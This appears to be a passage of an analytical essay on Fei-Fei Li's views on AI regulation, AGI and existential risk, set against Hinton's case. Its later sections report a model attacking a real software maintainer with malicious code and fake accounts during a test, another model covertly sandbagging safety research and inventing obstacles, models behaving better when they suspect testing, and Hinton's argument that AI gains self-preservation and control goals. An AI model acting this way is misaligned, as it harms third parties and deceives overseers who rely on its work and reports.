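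The report's recommendations apply mainly to developers, who it says should disclose more about their training data, their safety and security practices and the tests they run before release. It also favors protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. It treats the amount of computing used in training as a useful, though imperfect, way to decide which models to cover. Li had called SB 1047's use of computing power and cost "arbitrary".

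The report therefore qualifies "regulate uses, not development" a good deal. It accepts rules for developers that apply regardless of how a model is used, even before the worst harms have happened. It would not require permission to train or release a model, so it is still compatible with Li's wish to leave research free. Li led the report with two others, so it may contain compromises, but she put her name to it. It is more accurate to say that she thinks government should regulate risky uses and make the largest developers more open about their models.

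### SB 53

Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The table compares SB 53 with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047, as passed by the legislature | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue |
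| Before release | Test the model and withhold it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down copies they control | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
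| Public computing | Plans for CalCompute | Plans for CalCompute |

SB 53 regulates models, even though Newsom had asked for a bill about high-risk uses. It addresses several of Li's complaints. It doesn't require a kill switch, its revenue threshold exempts startups from the heaviest duties, and fines depend on what a developer does or fails to disclose rather than on how others misuse its model. It also lets academics read safety plans and test results that companies might otherwise have kept private.

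SB 53 offers weaker protection than SB 1047 would have. A large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its promises. But the law doesn't set a minimum standard for those promises, so a company could comply by publishing a poor plan and following it. The law also doesn't include the power to stop a dangerous release, which supporters of SB 1047 wanted. It relies on outsiders to find problems in the disclosures, and they need the expertise and computing power that Li wants government to fund.

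## Li's doubts about AGI and AI catastrophe, and the case against them

In the episode, Li and the hosts discuss the founding of AI and the meaning of "AGI." Possible's description of the episode includes the question of what the term actually means.

Li had discussed both subjects with Hoffman 13 months earlier in *The AI Optimist Club* (2023), a stage conversation led by the *Wired* writer Steven Levy. She wondered how AI's founders would have defined AGI. Alan Turing had asked whether machines could think, and John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky helped organize the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. Li said the Dartmouth group had written of a dream of thinking machines, not of "narrow AI" that does one task. If general intelligence was the goal all along, "AGI" is only another name for AI, and in her view the term came from industry.

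### What Li says about AGI

In October 2024, TechCrunch reported that Li had told a conference she didn't know what AGI meant. In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, she said she saw no difference between AI and AGI. Three months later, she called AGI "more a marketing term than a scientific term" on Lenny's Podcast (*The Godmother of AI on jobs, robots & why world models are next*, 2025). By June 2026 she was declining to engage with the term, according to CEOInterviews' *Fei-fei Li on AI public discourse*.

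Li did define AGI at the 2025 Masters of Scale summit, where she told Hoffman that to her it meant machine intelligence that matches human intelligence and in many cases exceeds it. Her definition is close to those of Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of Google DeepMind who think AGI is near.

| | What counts as AGI | When it might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Machine intelligence equal to people's, and often beyond it | No date; she says AI needs more innovation first |
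| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years, as of October 2026 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI": an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028, as of November 2026 |
| Hoffman | The AI nobody has invented yet | Never, because the label keeps moving |

Hassabis and Legg set different standards for AGI. Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly anyone could do that, so a system could meet Legg's definition but fail Hassabis's test.

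Li used a similar example on Lenny's Podcast, where she said nobody knew how to make AI derive equations of motion from the movements of the planets, as Isaac Newton did. She added that a model shown a video of a few office rooms couldn't count the chairs. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, so her remarks about abstraction already look dated, although proving a theorem is different from finding a law of physics.

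She is right that people use the term loosely, and money can depend on how they use it. Levy said that OpenAI's contracts contained a clause that would end their terms if the company reached AGI. But the term did not begin as marketing. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technology, and a few years later Legg suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title.

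A vague term also doesn't show that the danger is unreal. People can ask whether a model can break into computer systems unaided, or whether it deceives the people who test it, without deciding where AGI begins. Li's view that AI and AGI are the same thing even weakens her argument, since any danger people attribute to AGI would then be a danger of AI.

### Whether Li denies existential risk

Li's public statements don't deny existential risk. In *The AI Optimist Club* she said people need to recognize it, but that it was "right now the furthest" of AI's risks. She also acknowledged that AI might reach "a very dangerous point", which humanity would have to face collectively. When Lenny Rachitsky introduced her as an optimist who doesn't think AI will kill us, she answered that she was no utopian and that "we can screw this up". Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li* fairly describes existential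 worries as "not her priority".

She has said much less about why she thinks the risk is remote. According to *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI* (2024), the Computer History Museum's account of her talk there, she argued that hyperbole about existential harm ignores that AI is a physical system, housed in data centers and tied to human society. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, she said that AI was a powerful tool, not a conscious being.

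Neither point is very reassuring. People can turn off a data center, but only if they notice the problem in time and agree to act. Turning it off also becomes more disruptive as hospitals and banks come to depend on it, and a copy of the model may be running somewhere else. Consciousness doesn't matter here, because a chess program can beat a grandmaster without feeling any wish to win.

Levy asked Li and Hoffman why neither had signed the two open letters of 2023. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The other said in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Li replied that signing a letter takes a minute and building an institute takes five years. That explains how she spends her time, but someone who has built an institute can still sign a letter, and her answer doesn't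 address whether the second letter's claim was true.

Hoffman objected that a pandemic has no benefits, while AI might help stop the next one. He was right that the benefits should count in deciding whether to build AI, but they don't make an accident less likely. Some of the signatories were also building AI themselves because they expected large benefits.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

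Li makes this claim often. In 2023 she told Levy that she would worry if society spent its energy on the negative side of AI, and on the wrong problems there, instead of on disinformation, job disruption and bias. In August 2026 she told Bloomberg that stories about human extinction and AGI ruling people were distracting from real policy work, according to NetEase's Chinese version of the interview. Deepfakes are one of the harms she has in mind. Huxiu reports that she wants lawyers, ethicists, policymakers and engineers to work together against them, because the generative technology that helps train robots and develop medicines can also fake a video.

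Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, they showed different news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

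The experiments count against Li's claim as a description of public opinion. They don't test whether legislators run out of time or newspapers run out of space, which is closer to what she means. California's deepfake laws and SB 1047 show that a legislature can at least work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. Some measures also address both, such as giving outside researchers access to a model so they can check it for racial bias and dangerous abilities.

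Even if AI catastrophe is the "furthest" risk, it may still need early work. If the chance of extinction were only 1%, the expected loss would be 80 million lives out of a population of 8 billion. Li could fairly answer that nobody knows how to measure that chance, and that multiplying a tiny invented probability by 8 billion can justify almost any policy. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to rank the risk last with confidence.

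### Fear and people's sense of agency

In her recorded statements, Li mostly describes fear of AI as a result of losing agency, whereas critics of "doomers" often argue that fear takes away people's sense of agency. In December 2025 she told Ferriss, in *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI*, that anxiety was growing because some people felt they were losing their dignity, agency and part in the future. She made a similar point to Bloomberg in August 2026, saying that people gain dignity and agency when AI helps them do something they couldn't do before, and lose both when it is about to take their job.

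She does think the way people talk about AI makes the anxiety worse. At a Bloomberg event in June 2026, she said "doomism" and utopianism had dominated the debate. She said the lack of thoughtful discussion between those extremes "brews the kind of anxiety" she was describing, because ordinary people look for answers in that middle ground. By August she was criticizing Silicon Valley for its extreme stories, though she named no company. She also blamed herself, saying she sometimes felt that she and her colleagues hadn't communicated well enough with the public.

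A few days before the August interview appeared, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei explained public fear of AI differently. According to NetEase, he denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause and said the industry deserved more criticism for not delivering the benefits it had promised. Sam Altman of OpenAI is closer to Li's view. Transformer quotes him complaining about AI developers who announce a 25% chance of destroying the world and then race ahead anyway.

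Polls can't settle whether the warnings made the public more worried about AI. iFeng cites a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew's figure was 37% in 2021 and passed 50% in 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and both open letters appeared the following spring, so the product, the warnings or both could have caused the rise. The figure has changed little since, although the warnings have become louder, which fits Amodei's account somewhat better than Li's.

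Fear can also lead people to act. Americans who organize against data centers in their towns because of the water and electricity the centers use are exercising agency, even if Li regrets the backlash. PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI* reports her warning that the backlash threatens technological progress around the world. But she also told Ferriss that people should have a say in AI, which means accepting that some of them will oppose it.

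Her criticism of Silicon Valley is more convincing when it concerns power. She told Bloomberg that anyone who thinks they know better than everyone else what is best for humanity is dangerous. That is a reasonable objection to a company that warns of extinction and asks the public to trust it with the technology, but it doesn't show that the warning is wrong. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A company gains little when a senior employee says it has no plan, though some readers took his remarks as marketing.

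Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a wider gap between most people, who find AI only modestly useful, and many of its builders, who worry that it could destroy humanity. Better communication could make that gap less confusing, but it wouldn't show which side was right.

### Hinton's opposing case

Geoffrey Hinton, of the Toronto team that won the ImageNet contest, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He and Li are friends. She told Levy that she loved him "to pieces", and the two had debated existential and social risks in public that fall. They both spoke at Ai4 in August 2025, where Hinton repeated his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. CNN's report of the conference gives his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

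1. AI will probably become more intelligent than people, perhaps within 5 to 20 years.
2. An intelligent system with any goal will soon develop two further goals, to stay in existence and to gain more control, because both help it achieve the first.
3. People can't rely on keeping such a system submissive, because it will find ways around them. Hinton compared this to an adult bribing a three-year-old with candy.
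4. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Developers should therefore try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people even when it is stronger than they are.

Hinton admitted he didn't know how to do this technically. Li told CNN that he was framing the problem the wrong way. She wanted human-centered AI that preserves people's dignity and agency, and said that nobody should ever have to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful.

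Li has a good objection to the fourth step. A mother makes decisions for her baby, so even if Hinton's plan worked, people might survive as well-treated dependents. Someone who cares about agency should want more than that. But her reply doesn't address the first three steps. Hinton was predicting what a very capable system would do, and Li answered with a principle about how people should treat one another and their tools. If he is right about the second and third steps, a machine could take away people's agency without anyone choosing to give it up.

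Hinton's case has gaps too. The second step is plausible for a system that plans far ahead in pursuit of a fixed goal, but today's training methods may not produce one. To take control, a system would also need resources besides intelligence, such as money, access to computers or people willing to help it. His 10% to 20% is a personal judgment, not a calculation, so it shouldn't be read as more precise than Li's "furthest".

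### Two cases of unintended behavior

Li's principle that AI has no values apart from people's would answer Hinton if it were true in the sense that a machine couldn't have goals its makers hadn't given it.

The way developers train models makes that doubtful. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The developer chooses the tasks and the scores but doesn't directly specify the resulting habits. A habit that earned high scores in training may later appear in situations the developer never considered.

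The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described one such case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a cyber test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately about such an attack, it often said attacking would be harmful. The model could therefore state the relevant human value and still act against it.

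OpenAI reported the other case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not find out exactly why. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior.

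The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The doubts sound like human values, which a model could have learned from human writing, so in one sense Li's claim holds. But OpenAI didn't intend the model to act on them by secretly doing worse work.

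Neither case comes close to human extinction, and in neither does a model try to preserve itself or take control of anything beyond its task. But they do show that "human values" can mean either values that some people hold or the values a system's makers want it to act on. Li's claim is defensible in the first sense but false in the second, which is the only sense that would make AI safe.

### The reply open to Li

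Li could answer that people made the important choices in both cases. Anthropic decided how to train Claude. The cyber test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI chose the scores for its reinforcement learning and gave the model tasks that it might reasonably have refused. She could add that later Claude models attacked less often in the institute's tests, which suggests that developers can correct this behavior. On this view, talking about what AI "wants" lets companies treat their own decisions as outside their control.

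This is a good argument about responsibility, but the evidence of improvement is weaker than it looks because the later models also produced statements that they were being tested more often. They may have learned to behave well in general, or only when they identify a situation as a possible test.

People can also be responsible for something they can't control. A chemical company is responsible for a leak, but the people who live near the plant also want to know whether the company can prevent the next one. Hinton could accept everything in Li's reply and still expect a catastrophe, because people can choose how to train a system without being able to choose or predict what it will do.

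Li's colleague John Etchemendy touched on this in their Hoover Institution interview. He recalled the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down over the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing 290 people, and blamed the ship's automated Aegis system. He said people using such systems have to be vigilant that the systems do what they intend. But the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending, and the captain gave the order to fire. The example supports Li's view that people are responsible, but it also shows that a human decision offers little protection when there are only minutes to make it.

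Li has said that if AI reaches a very dangerous point, people must face it together. She hasn't said how they would recognize that point or who could make competing companies stop. The California report she co-led contains part of an answer. It recommends incident reporting and legal protection for outside testers, which could both help people notice a problem like OpenAI's before the systems involved become more powerful.
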